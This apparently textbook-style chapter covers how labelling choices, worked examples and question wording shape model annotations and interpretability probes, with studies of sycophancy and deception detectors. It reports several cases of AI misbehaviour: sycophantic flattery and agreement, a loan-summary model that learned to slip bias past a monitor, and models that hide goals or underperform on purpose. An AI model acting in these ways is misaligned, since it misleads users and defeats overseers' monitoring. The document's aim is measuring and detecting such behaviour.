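A model may copy the labels of similar examples without working out the rule behind them. Mishra and colleagues gave models a codebook and the labelled examples most similar to each text. Adding the examples raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.404 to 0.551 on party manifestos and from 0.548 to 0.774 on reports of political violence. Giving each text the most common label among its nearest examples, without a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement. Random examples lowered the scores in all 12 comparisons.

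Changing the labels on the examples moved the models' answers towards the new labels. Models also followed a rearranged definition much more often when the examples agreed with it, so examples can help a researcher whose model ignores the written definition. But examples from an older dataset can also carry over that dataset's concept.

Both an example's label and its content can affect the answer. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided 65 borderline requests under written policies, such as a refund request for a game the customer had played for an hour longer than the policy allowed. With each request, the model saw three near-copies that differed in a few details. The changed details justified approval in one set of near-copies and denial in the other. The table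 shows how often the model approved the original request.

| Decision recorded on the near-copies | Near-copies that deserved approval | Near-copies that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by about 42 points on average. The content of the cases had the opposite effect. Without recorded decisions, the model approved 26 points less often after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the new request looked weak by comparison. Even correctly labelled approvals lowered the approval rate below the 55.1% measured with no past cases. The effect was about as large on requests that human annotators would have approved, so it wasn't simply a correction of lenient decisions.

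The worked examples in a guideline are seldom near-copies of the text an annotator is reading. They are closer to the cases in Yao and colleagues' second experiment, which were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. In that experiment, the recorded decisions moved approval by only 9 points, but the content still moved it by 22. For ordinary worked examples, the contrast may therefore be a bigger problem than copied labels. Using near misses from both sides is a sensible precaution, but the study didn't test it, because the three cases always came from the same side.

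The order and number of examples can matter too. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) cites earlier research in which a model's performance ranged from the best available to chance depending on the order of the examples. Adding examples often improved accuracy but did little to reduce this variation. Ke and colleagues found that the number of examples had a much smaller effect. Average accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.8% with one to five examples, though their prompts also contained the learned rules.

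*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites a comparison of seven ways to select examples for judging whether a document is relevant to a search query. The comparison tested only one small model, and its advice was to use many examples from the same query. This fits the gain that Huynh and colleagues saw from three scored essays on the same topic, given together with added context.

A researcher can check for these problems by labelling the pilot texts several times, changing the order of the examples or replacing one near miss with another that has the same answer. If many more labels change than when the labelling is repeated with nothing changed, the examples are affecting the answers in ways the researcher didn't intend. The test has to exclude the texts used as examples, since the annotator has already seen their answers.

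### Graded examples that taught mostly flattery

Examples can also over-represent one form of a concept. A dataset in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) is a strong case of this. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues wanted examples of sycophancy at different strengths so they could find the parts of a model's activations that grow with it.

They started with 25 prompts in which a person describes their background and asks a question they probably have a view on. A model wrote a neutral reply to each, then rewrote it three times to be more and more sycophantic and three times in the other direction. This produced 175 replies at seven levels, from −3 to +3. A language model then rated every reply from 0 to 4 on seven attributes, four of which appear here.

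| Level | Overt flattery | Over-eagerness | Belief conformity | Failure to correct false assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| −2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.56 | 0.16 |
| +1 | 4.00 | 3.84 | 1.68 | 0.32 |
| +2 | 4.00 | 3.68 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| +3 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Average rise per level | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

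Flattery rose by 0.85 points per level, while belief conformity, or agreement with the user's views, rose by only 0.15. The replies at the two highest levels agreed with the user less than the neutral replies did. Flattery also doesn't increase steadily across the levels, since it reaches its maximum at +1 and stays there.

The rewriting instructions probably explain much of this. The model had to add agreement, enthusiasm and compliments while keeping the core information and adjusting the tone. It is harder to switch to the user's opinion without changing the content of a reply than it is to add praise.

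An overall score didn't reveal the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each reply's sycophancy from −10 to 10, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the intended levels. Its instructions defined sycophancy as agreeing with, validating or adopting the user's premise. Yet it gave the replies at level +2 an average of 9.9, when their belief conformity was only 0.96 out of 4. A longer version of the instructions included a sample sycophantic reply that began by praising the user's "profound insight".

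The imbalance carried over into the interpretability results. Bohacek and colleagues used a tool that breaks activations into separate features, and selected those whose average strength stayed the same or rose from the neutral level to either extreme. The combined strength of the selected features had a correlation of 0.75 with flattery but only 0.03 with belief conformity, compared with 0.11 for random features. Bohacek and colleagues conclude that the features track sycophancy and not surface characteristics, which is fair if sycophancy means flattery but not if it means telling people what they want to believe.

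To avoid this, the researcher can vary one part of the concept at a time. For example, a user might say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The reply "Yes, it is" agrees with a false belief but doesn't flatter the user, while "What a brilliant question! Sadly, it isn't" flatters the user and disagrees. If sycophancy here means agreeing with the user, the first reply is a positive example and the second is a negative one. Including both discourages annotators from treating praise as the sign of sycophancy.

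### Labelling by precedent

Worked examples usually supplement a definition, but *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) replaced written rules with past decisions, much as courts use precedents. For each new text, the system retrieved 15 similar cases. A person or a language model marked the cases that applied, and the decisions in those cases determined the answer.

Chen and Zhang tested this on comment moderation in three Reddit communities and on toxicity ratings from two groups of people. In four of the five groups, decisions based on precedents matched the group's own significantly more often than decisions based on written guidelines. The difference was 16 to 23 percentage points when people made the decisions and 21 to 33 when language models did. In the fifth group, the forum AmItheAsshole, the difference wasn't significant. Chen and Zhang suspect that the choice of method mattered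 less there because the moderators tolerate ambiguous comments.

The human participants also gave a final answer of their own, which didn't have to follow the precedents they had marked. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these answers were not significantly more accurate than answers based on the guidelines. The gain therefore seems to have come from having to follow the precedents rather than just reading them. Annotators who read worked examples may likewise keep using their own notion of the concept.

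The comparison favours precedents somewhat, because the past cases and the correct answers came from the same records, while the written guidelines were general and nobody had sharpened them for the test. Precedents also keep new labels consistent with old ones, even if the old ones don't fit the target concept. The method therefore suits questions about a particular group's judgement, such as what a community finds offensive. For envy, where the researcher has a definition, precedents are more useful for borderline texts that the written rules don't settle.

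A collection of precedents also needs regular checks, because wrong labels can cause wrong decisions on new texts. When Yao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the stored decisions at random, new decisions shifted by about 18 points toward the false labels. Having a model decide each retrieved case again before showing it removed most of the shift, but the model's own mistakes then affected some new decisions.

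## What a changed question does to claims about the model

Adding a rule, a subquestion or a worked example to a question changes some of the labels, which changes the probe and possibly the claim about what the model represents.

A difference-in-means direction, which many researchers use instead of a fitted classifier, makes this easy to see. The researcher averages the activations of the texts labelled yes, does the same for the texts labelled no, and subtracts:

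w = mean(activations of yes texts) − mean(activations of no texts)

Suppose a model has only two activations. The first is 1 when a chatbot's reply repeats a user's false claim, the second is 1 when the reply flatters the user, and each is 0 otherwise. Four replies, one of each possible kind, give the activations (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

| Question | Replies labelled yes | Direction w |
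|---|---|---|
| Does the reply repeat a false claim? | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Does the reply flatter the user? | (0, 1), (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Is the reply sycophantic in either way? | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (0.67, 0.67) |

The replies and activations are the same in every row. A researcher who asked only the last question would find a direction that perfectly separates the labels and might report that the model has a single representation of sycophancy.

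Real models leave even more room for error. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that many directions fit the labels when a training set has fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred texts, the labels alone can't determine which concept the probe has found.

### Sycophancy as three questions

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether real models keep different kinds of sycophancy apart. They labelled agreement by comparing the user's claim, the model's answer and the correct answer. These are the labels for 18 − 12:

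| User's claim | Model's answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Sycophantic agreement |
| 6 | 6 | Genuine agreement |
| 5 | 6 | Correct disagreement |
| 6 | 5 | Incorrect disagreement |

Sycophantic praise had its own yes/no label, which covered exaggerated praise of the user whether or not the answer was right. "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5" therefore counts as both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. The researchers also included near misses, such as "That's a passable question", so that merely commenting on the user or the question wasn't enough for a yes.

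If a model answers that 18 − 12 is 5 even when the user makes no claim, the error isn't sycophancy. The researchers therefore kept an item only if the model answered it correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts when the user made no claim. The model also had to assign the correct answer about 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely one.

They didn't try to separate sycophantic praise from genuine praise, because there is no objective standard for how much praise a person deserves. A five-year-old might deserve praise for working out 18 − 12. Their prompts instead introduced the user as a mathematics professor, for whom "brilliant" is plainly too much. This avoids the unclear cases, but the results apply only to blatant flattery.

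The items came from arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple factual statements. For each behaviour, the researchers calculated a difference-in-means direction from the activations at the end of the reply. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the main model, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost the same, with a similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 their similarity had dropped to 0.07, although it rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 throughout. Four other models showed the same pattern.

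A model might have separate directions without using them separately. To test this, the researchers steered each model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations while it produced its answer. They subtracted the direction for genuine agreement because the unsteered model already agreed with every correct claim. Each cell gives the average change in the targeted behaviour, then the largest average change in either of the other behaviours, in percentage points.

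| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Steering one behaviour mostly left the others unchanged. The clearest exception was in Llama, where steering praise changed another behaviour by 7.9 points. Steering also stayed selective after the researchers removed the directions for the other two behaviours from the activations.

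This is good evidence for splitting the question. If the models had a single mechanism for sycophancy, more praise should have come with more false agreement. An intervention that stops a model from flattering users may therefore leave it just as willing to confirm their mistakes, and an intervention aimed at "agreement" may make it reject correct claims. Earlier researchers could still steer sycophancy with one direction because a mixed direction such as (0.67, 0.67) overlaps with both parts.

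### How much the separation shows

Two labels can have separate directions even if the model doesn't represent each label separately. Suppose that one activation is 1 when the model agrees with the user, another is 1 when its answer is false, and the four rows of the grid are equally common. The direction for sycophantic agreement is (0.67, 0.67) and the one for genuine agreement is (0.67, −0.67), which are perpendicular. If the early layers represent only agreement, both directions are (0.67, 0) there.

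This is close to the pattern that Vennemeyer and colleagues found. It could also explain the selective steering, because pushing a model towards agreement conflicts with pushing it towards a false answer when the user's claim is true. The models may therefore represent agreement and falsehood, and "sycophantic agreement" may be our name for the combination. The researchers leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. Splitting the question is right in either case, but the experiments don't show that the models have a dedicated representation of sycophantic agreement.

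The researchers state three limits. They studied only three behaviours, not others such as emotional validation and mimicry. They used only linear methods on one part of the model's activations, and they had no realistic benchmark for praise. To measure praise under steering, they made the model complete the phrase "you are" and classified the adjective, which is weak evidence of how often the model would flatter someone in an ordinary reply.

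The effects were also much smaller on less controlled data. In a test of 2,451 questions about common misconceptions, steering towards sycophantic agreement raised its rate from 49.8% to 52.7%, and steering away lowered it to 45.3%. The rate of genuine agreement changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. In longer conversations, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for steering towards genuine agreement. But the two directions hardly differed in how much they increased the number of times the model changed its position (0.14 and 0.10, respectively).

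Splitting sycophancy in other ways leads to different claims. The scale that Rehani and colleagues built from people's ratings measures uncritical agreement, regardless of whether the user is right, while the graded examples of Bohacek and colleagues mostly represented flattery. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) divides sycophantic agreement itself into subtypes.

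Finding separate directions doesn't establish that there are separate mechanisms. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compared three modes of sycophancy. One relied on identifiable attention heads, the components that carry information between words. The other two had separable representations but depended on more widely distributed mechanisms.

### One instruction pair or several

Some probes are trained without an annotator. In a common method for detecting deception, researchers give a model the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, then train a probe to predict which instruction the model received. The label comes from the instruction, so the pair of instructions replaces the concept question.

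Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied the effect of changing the instruction pair. In the default pair, one instruction was to pretend to be an honest person and the other was to pretend to be a deceptive one. They wrote 16 alternative pairs for particular types of deception, and others that varied only the framing. For concealment, the deceptive instruction was to hide how the model knew something or leave out relevant context. For dishonesty under pressure, it was to give the more convenient answer even if it was inaccurate.

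They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the selection of word-pieces. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the selection of word-pieces. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how much the available options differed, but they show that the wording of the instruction mattered a lot.

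The researchers then tested probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive reply a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Probe | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Default instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on held-out examples | 0.721 |
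| Best probe for a deception type, chosen separately for each dataset | 0.797 |

The researchers chose the probes in the last row after seeing how all of them performed on the same data. Some of the gain is therefore luck, since the best of 16 scores tends to be high by chance. To check how much of the gain would hold on other data, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

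They also generated new data for each type of deception so they could match a probe to each type in advance. The matched probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three of 16 probes in eight. A random ranking would put it in the top three in three cases on average. Matching seems to help, but 0.797 is a ceiling, and a researcher who chooses a probe beforehand should expect less.

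The largest gain came on prompts that press a model to lie about facts it knows. The default probe's AUC was only 0.374, so it usually gave honest replies the higher score, while the probe for dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. In a similar scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and an airline executive asks whether the company knew of software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The default probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe for overt lies did not. The researchers suggest that the default probe may react to the model telling the truth when its role calls for a lie.

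Probes trained on each dataset's own labels scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained something that separated the labels, although the default instruction pair often did not reveal it.

Finer distinctions between types didn't always produce different probes. Six of the 16, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, gave scores that correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.97. A researcher who splits a question this finely may end up with several probes that measure nearly the same thing.

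More recent probes perform better, but their results still vary with the type of deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979 for falsification alone and 0.943 for a target that also includes concealment and equivocation. At a cut-off that flags 2% of neutral turns, the probes caught 56.8% of positive cases for the first target and 35.9% for the second. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports an AUC of at least 0.98 for politically motivated falsehoods in all but the smallest model tested. Its probes also did well on most models trained to deny a hidden goal, but reached only 0.63 on a model that hid its mathematical ability.

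### Why deception is hard to label

Choosing a probe for a type of deception only helps if the test labels are right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To apply that label, researchers have to judge what the model believes and wants, and they often can't determine either from the text.

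Strategy can be hard to tell from reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be misleading its owner, or may have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to summarize loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor failed to detect. The summaries would look the same whether the model planned this or only acquired a habit. A longer guideline can't supply the missing information. The researcher needs experiments that change what the model has reason to believe and show whether its behaviour changes too.

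Role-play also makes it hard to judge whether a model is being dishonest. In one benchmark prompt, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether documents are secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it wrote the scene like a novel, describing its posture and steady voice. The benchmark would mark this as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. A guideline can make the question clearer by stating whether lies told in a role count as dishonest, but it can't show whether the model took the situation for fiction.

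Prompts may also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think its belief about its identity may have changed, in which case "I am Qwen" is false but not a lie. Getting the model to drop the benchmark's characters was much easier, since telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked.

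A researcher could instead ask whether the model states something it believes to be false. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but Smith and colleagues point out that this question has similar problems. The researcher still has to know what the model believes in that context and decide whether fiction counts as false. It also leaves out misleading replies that contain no false statement, such as the evasions and half-truths in the taxonomy that Natarajan and colleagues used.

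### Whose belief makes an answer a lie

Some researchers have already made this substitution without saying so. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) reviewed the training data of eight earlier probes and concluded that several "deception" probes are in effect trained to detect lies.

Even "lie" needs a definition when a model plays a role. A model told to be a flat-earther stays in character when it says the Earth is flat, but it contradicts what it would say as an ordinary assistant. Von Klinski and colleagues call this a lie because users receive the same false information whether or not the model is playing a role. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie.

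They tested the probes on 8,916 replies from three models and 15 characters, including astrologers and medieval physicians. In the easier test, truthful replies followed the ordinary assistant prompt and false ones followed the character's prompt, so the prompt alone revealed the label. In the harder test, both kinds of reply followed the character's prompt. The researchers also checked whether the probes confused truth with following instructions. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the format, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table shows some of the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

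| How the researchers trained the probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Labelling replies by the character's beliefs instead would reverse every label in the same-prompt test. The probe based on "Did you lie?" would then score 0.672 instead of 0.328, and the new probe would fall from 0.976 to 0.024. Which probe scores higher therefore depends on the chosen definition, even though the model and its replies are the same.

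To separate truth from obedience, the researchers trained the new probe on simple facts and on questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising, and its result on the characters is better evidence that the change helped. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the study's tests for such confusions, but scored only 0.171 when both replies followed the character's prompt. The study covered only single exchanges and models with up to 70 billion parameters.

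*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes trained on instructions could tell honest from deceptive instructions even when the reply stated no value and so couldn't be a lie. A high score for separating the instructions is therefore not enough to show that a probe detects lying.

### When a broad question is more useful

A narrow question makes a claim about a model more precise, but it isn't always better for describing texts. Oda and colleagues tested this with their hierarchy of questions for text embeddings. They divided about 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters and then repeatedly split each cluster into five. A language model wrote questions that distinguished each cluster from the others. The second level had 861 questions, the third 3,462 and the fourth 13,914.

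Deeper levels did better when all the questions at a level were used. On a test of how well embeddings match people's ratings of sentence similarity, the average correlation rose from 0.669 at the first level to 0.743, 0.788 and 0.793 at the next three. The last step added more than 10,000 questions but raised the correlation by only 0.005.

The deeper levels also had more questions, so the researchers randomly sampled them to match the numbers at the broader levels. When an answer needed a probability above 0.7 to count as yes in the embedding, the broad questions usually did better, especially when there were few of them. With a cut-off of 0.3, the levels hardly differed.

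Oda and colleagues explain that, with a strict cut-off, nearly every text gets a no to a narrow question, so each answer provides little information. If half of the texts get a yes to a broad question, each answer carries 1 bit of information. If only 1% get a yes to a narrow one, each answer carries about 0.08 bits, and it would take at least twelve such questions to provide as much information as the broad one. The broad questions had this advantage at a cut-off that lowered overall performance, so the finding matters most to someone who wants a short list of yes answers to read.

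A question can also be broad without being vague. A guideline can give "Does the text discuss health?" a clear boundary without restricting it to, say, blood pressure. For an embedding built from a few dozen questions, clarifying broad questions may therefore be more useful than replacing them with narrow ones.

### Starting from a feature of the model

So far the researcher has started with a concept and looked for it in the model. Many interpretability projects start with the model instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researcher picks a feature, reads the texts that activate it most and writes a description. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats such a description as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves.

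For example, an existing description of one feature was "lasting, enduring, eternal states". *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) proposed "forever" instead, because the feature responded most strongly to that word in many contexts. As questions, the old description would be "Does the text describe a lasting state?", and the new one would be "Does the text contain the word 'forever'?"

This change would be drift for a researcher who wants to study the idea of permanence, because the new question excludes "they never parted" and includes "the queue took forever". It is a correction if the researcher wants to describe the feature, since the description then has to match the feature rather than a prior concept. Drift in that case would mean adopting a description that fits the feature's behaviour less well, even if it sounds more meaningful. The first researcher would therefore check the answers against their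 own considered verdicts, and the second would check them against the feature's activity on new texts.

A description can pass the second check and still not identify the feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls it descriptive collision when several features have the same description. The amount that descriptions reveal about which feature someone has in mind is the mutual information between features (F) and descriptions (A):

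I(F; A) = log₂ N − Σₐ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

N is the number of features and nₐ is the number that share description *a*. The first term is the information needed to pick out one feature, and the sum is the average uncertainty left after reading its description.

In a set of eight features, four have the description "plural nouns", two have "singular verbs", and the other two each have a unique description. Identifying one of the eight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Once the description is known, the average remaining uncertainty is (4/8) × 2 + (2/8) × 1 = 1.25 bits, so the descriptions provide 1.75 bits. If closer study shows that two of the "plural nouns" features respond mainly in algebra and the other two in science texts, adding this distinction to their descriptions reduces the remaining uncertainty to 0.75 bits, so the descriptions provide 2.25 bits.

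McCann applied the formula to descriptions that experts had written by hand for 722 features from two small language models. The experts used only 235 different descriptions, and 82% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. The descriptions provided 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed to identify a feature, leaving 2.85 bits, which is equivalent to choosing among about seven features. The usual score can't reveal this, because it only measures how well a description predicts when one feature is active. Two features that respond to the same texts and share a description get the same score.

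The formula doesn't measure whether the descriptions are true, so calling the features "1", "2" and "3" would give a perfect result. Some collisions are harmless, since a model may represent the same concept in several layers. McCann proposes a stricter test that compares a feature with similar ones. A judge gets only the feature's description and two texts, one that activates the feature but not its neighbour and one that activates the neighbour but not the feature, and chooses the text that fits the description better. A description that suits both features equally would score about 0.5. McCann has not yet run this test. The data cover only one collection of human descriptions, so the rate for descriptions written by language models is unknown.

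Mixing the two starting points can produce false claims. A researcher may start with a concept such as reasoning, select the features that are more active in reasoning texts, and call them reasoning features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that many features selected this way are better explained as responses to linguistic cues. If such a feature turned out to respond to a word like "therefore", the researcher would be right to change its description to "therefore", but would also have to withdraw the claim about reasoning, because the new description no longer describes that concept.

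## How agreement can rise while the target concept is lost

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a model represents the concept of misleading its users. In this invented example, the researcher reads 200 chatbot replies closely, without a guideline, and decides that 60 of them mislead the user. Good labels should match these considered verdicts.

Several annotators then answer the question "Does the reply mislead the user?" with no further instructions. Each catches 48 of the 60 misleading replies and wrongly flags 15 of the other 140. They make mistakes on different replies, so the kappa between any two of them is only 0.47.

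The researcher therefore changes the question to "Does the reply contain a false statement?" Annotators can check this by looking up the facts, and they now agree almost perfectly. But 20 of the misleading replies contain nothing false. One recommends a car by quoting its good reviews and leaves out that the maker has recalled it. Another 15 replies, which the researcher doesn't count as misleading, contain honest mistakes such as a wrong date.

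| Question and annotators | Misleading replies found (of 60) | Other replies flagged (of 140) | Kappa between annotators | Kappa with the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does it mislead?", one annotator | 48 | 15 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| "Does it mislead?", majority of three | about 54 | about 4 | | 0.87 |
| "Does it contain a false statement?", one annotator | 40 | 15 | almost 1 | 0.57 |
| "Does it contain a false statement?", majority of three | 40 | 15 | | 0.57 |

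If a paper reported only annotator agreement, the new question would look like a great improvement, even though its labels are further from what the researcher wanted to study.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

One annotator misses a misleading reply 20% of the time. A majority of three misses it only if at least two annotators do, which happens about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). Taking the majority of three also cuts wrong flags from 11% to 3%. A majority of five would reach a kappa of 0.94 with the verdicts. Extra annotators can't help with the false-statement question, because they all apply the same rule to the recalled car and get the same wrong answer.

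This calculation assumes that the annotators' errors are independent. If they all overlooked the same 12 replies and wrongly flagged the same 15, they would agree perfectly, but their majority would still score only 0.68. Low agreement can therefore be a less serious problem than shared errors, since averaging may remove some of the errors that annotators don't share.

The two kinds of error also affect a probe differently. In a simplified model with two activations, the first is 1 if a reply misleads and the second is 1 if it contains a false statement. The difference-in-means direction from the considered verdicts is (1, 0.56). The second number is above zero because most of the misleading replies also contain false statements. If the annotators' errors are unrelated to the activations, the vague question gives (0.67, 0.38) on average, which is the same direction at two-thirds of the length.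 The false-statement question gives (0.59, 1), so its probe responds more to false statements than to misleading.

### Four routes to drift

A question drifts when what it measures moves away from the target concept. Drift can raise agreement in several ways, and the false-statement question is an example of only one.

A guideline may settle an ambiguity the wrong way. "Mislead" can refer to what the speaker intends or to what the user ends up believing. Suppose the researcher cares about the user's beliefs, but under the guideline annotators answer yes only if the reply seems designed to deceive. They stop disagreeing about replies that create a false impression by accident, because they now answer no to all of them. Agreement might have risen just as much under the other reading, so the rise doesn't show which reading was right.

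The researcher may also replace the concept with something easier to check, as in the invented example. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) audited 300 rubric criteria before building its benchmark. Most were directly verifiable, and the main source of noise was criteria with no fixed reference to make yes/no labels reproducible. Anyone who wants clean labels will therefore be drawn to the verifiable criteria, whether or not those cover what matters.

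A substitute can look safe because it matches the concept in the pilot. *Discourse on measurement* gives the example of weighing stacks of identical blocks on a balance and measuring their heights with a ruler. The two measurements rise together perfectly, even though one is of mass and the other is of height. They would no longer do so if someone mixed blocks of wood and lead. Similarly, false statements may be a good sign of misleading replies until a developer trains a chatbot to avoid false statements and it learns to mislead with true ones.

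Leaving out a part of the concept that causes disagreement can also raise agreement. In the envy question, annotators disagree most about whether the speaker feels discontent. Dropping that subquestion would raise agreement, but then the friend who admires the holiday photos would count as envious. *Testing and Validating Green Dental Laboratory 'Knowledge, Attitude, and Practice' (KAP) Scale* reports a real case from a questionnaire about dental technicians' attitudes to environmentally friendly work. Four reverse-worded items had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.44 with the rest of the scale, compared with 0.82 to 0.90 for the other attitude items. Removing them gave the scale a clearer structure, but it also removed the content about the cost and practical burden of green practices.

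Finally, the researcher may keep the question and drop the borderline texts, as the filter for the envy and ambition datasets did. Suppose the researcher with the 200 replies keeps only those on which three annotators gave the same answer to the vague question. About 131 replies remain, with perfect agreement by construction and almost all labels correct. But the filter removes 29 of the 60 misleading replies (48%), compared with 29% of the others. With real annotators, the misleading replies it removes would mostly be the subtle ones, so a probe could do very well on the remaining texts and still fail on the misleading replies that users are least likely to see through.

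### Rewriting the criteria that models dispute

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether raising agreement also brings labels closer to people's judgements. Their procedure compares the answers of several language models to find unclear parts of a rubric, then repairs those parts without human labels. This would be useful if it worked, because human labels are the expensive part of most projects.

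The researchers used five models as annotators: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Opus 5.5 was also the editor. It split the existing rubrics into narrower criteria but left one dataset's 34 official criteria unchanged, for a total of 75 criteria. The five models then judged a fifth of the texts on each criterion, with a short reason, and the researchers calculated how often pairs of models disagreed.

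For each quality being rated, such as fluency, the researchers selected the most disputed criteria, up to five and never more than half. The editor rewrote each one once, after seeing the texts that had divided the models and the models' reasons. If all five models agreed that some texts passed and others failed, the researchers attached up to two pairs, each with one passing and one failing text, as worked examples. These examples were clear cases by design, so they probably did little to define the boundary between passing and failing.

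Adding examples or context to almost any part of a rubric might raise agreement, so a gain alone wouldn't show that choosing the disputed criteria mattered. Han and Kim therefore included a control in which the editor rewrote criteria chosen at random from those not selected. The editor rewrote 23 criteria in each version, using the same instructions and the same rule for attaching examples.

The models scored the remaining texts with every version of the rubrics. The texts came from three datasets with existing human labels:

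- **SummEval:** 400 news summaries, which three experts rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities.
- **HealthBench:** 1,000 items from medical conversations, for which physicians had decided whether a reply met a criterion.
- **USR Topical-Chat:** 360 chatbot replies, which three people rated on six qualities.

Han and Kim wrote down their hypotheses and tests before the models scored these texts. They counted a rise in Krippendorff's alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. They measured how well the models' scores matched people's using Kendall's tau on SummEval, macro-F1 on HealthBench and rank correlation on USR. The table gives the changes after rewriting the disputed criteria, with 95% intervals.

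| Dataset | Alpha, compared with the original rubric | Alpha, compared with random rewrites | Match with people, compared with the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

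On SummEval, the models agreed more after the editor rewrote the disputed criteria, but hardly any more after it rewrote random ones. Disagreement between models therefore helped show where they read the rubric differently. However, the models' match with the experts did not detectably change. The other two datasets showed no effect by the researchers' criteria. The intervals for alpha on USR and for the match with people on HealthBench exclude zero, but neither result was significant after correction for the nine tests, and the gain on USR was also below 0.05.

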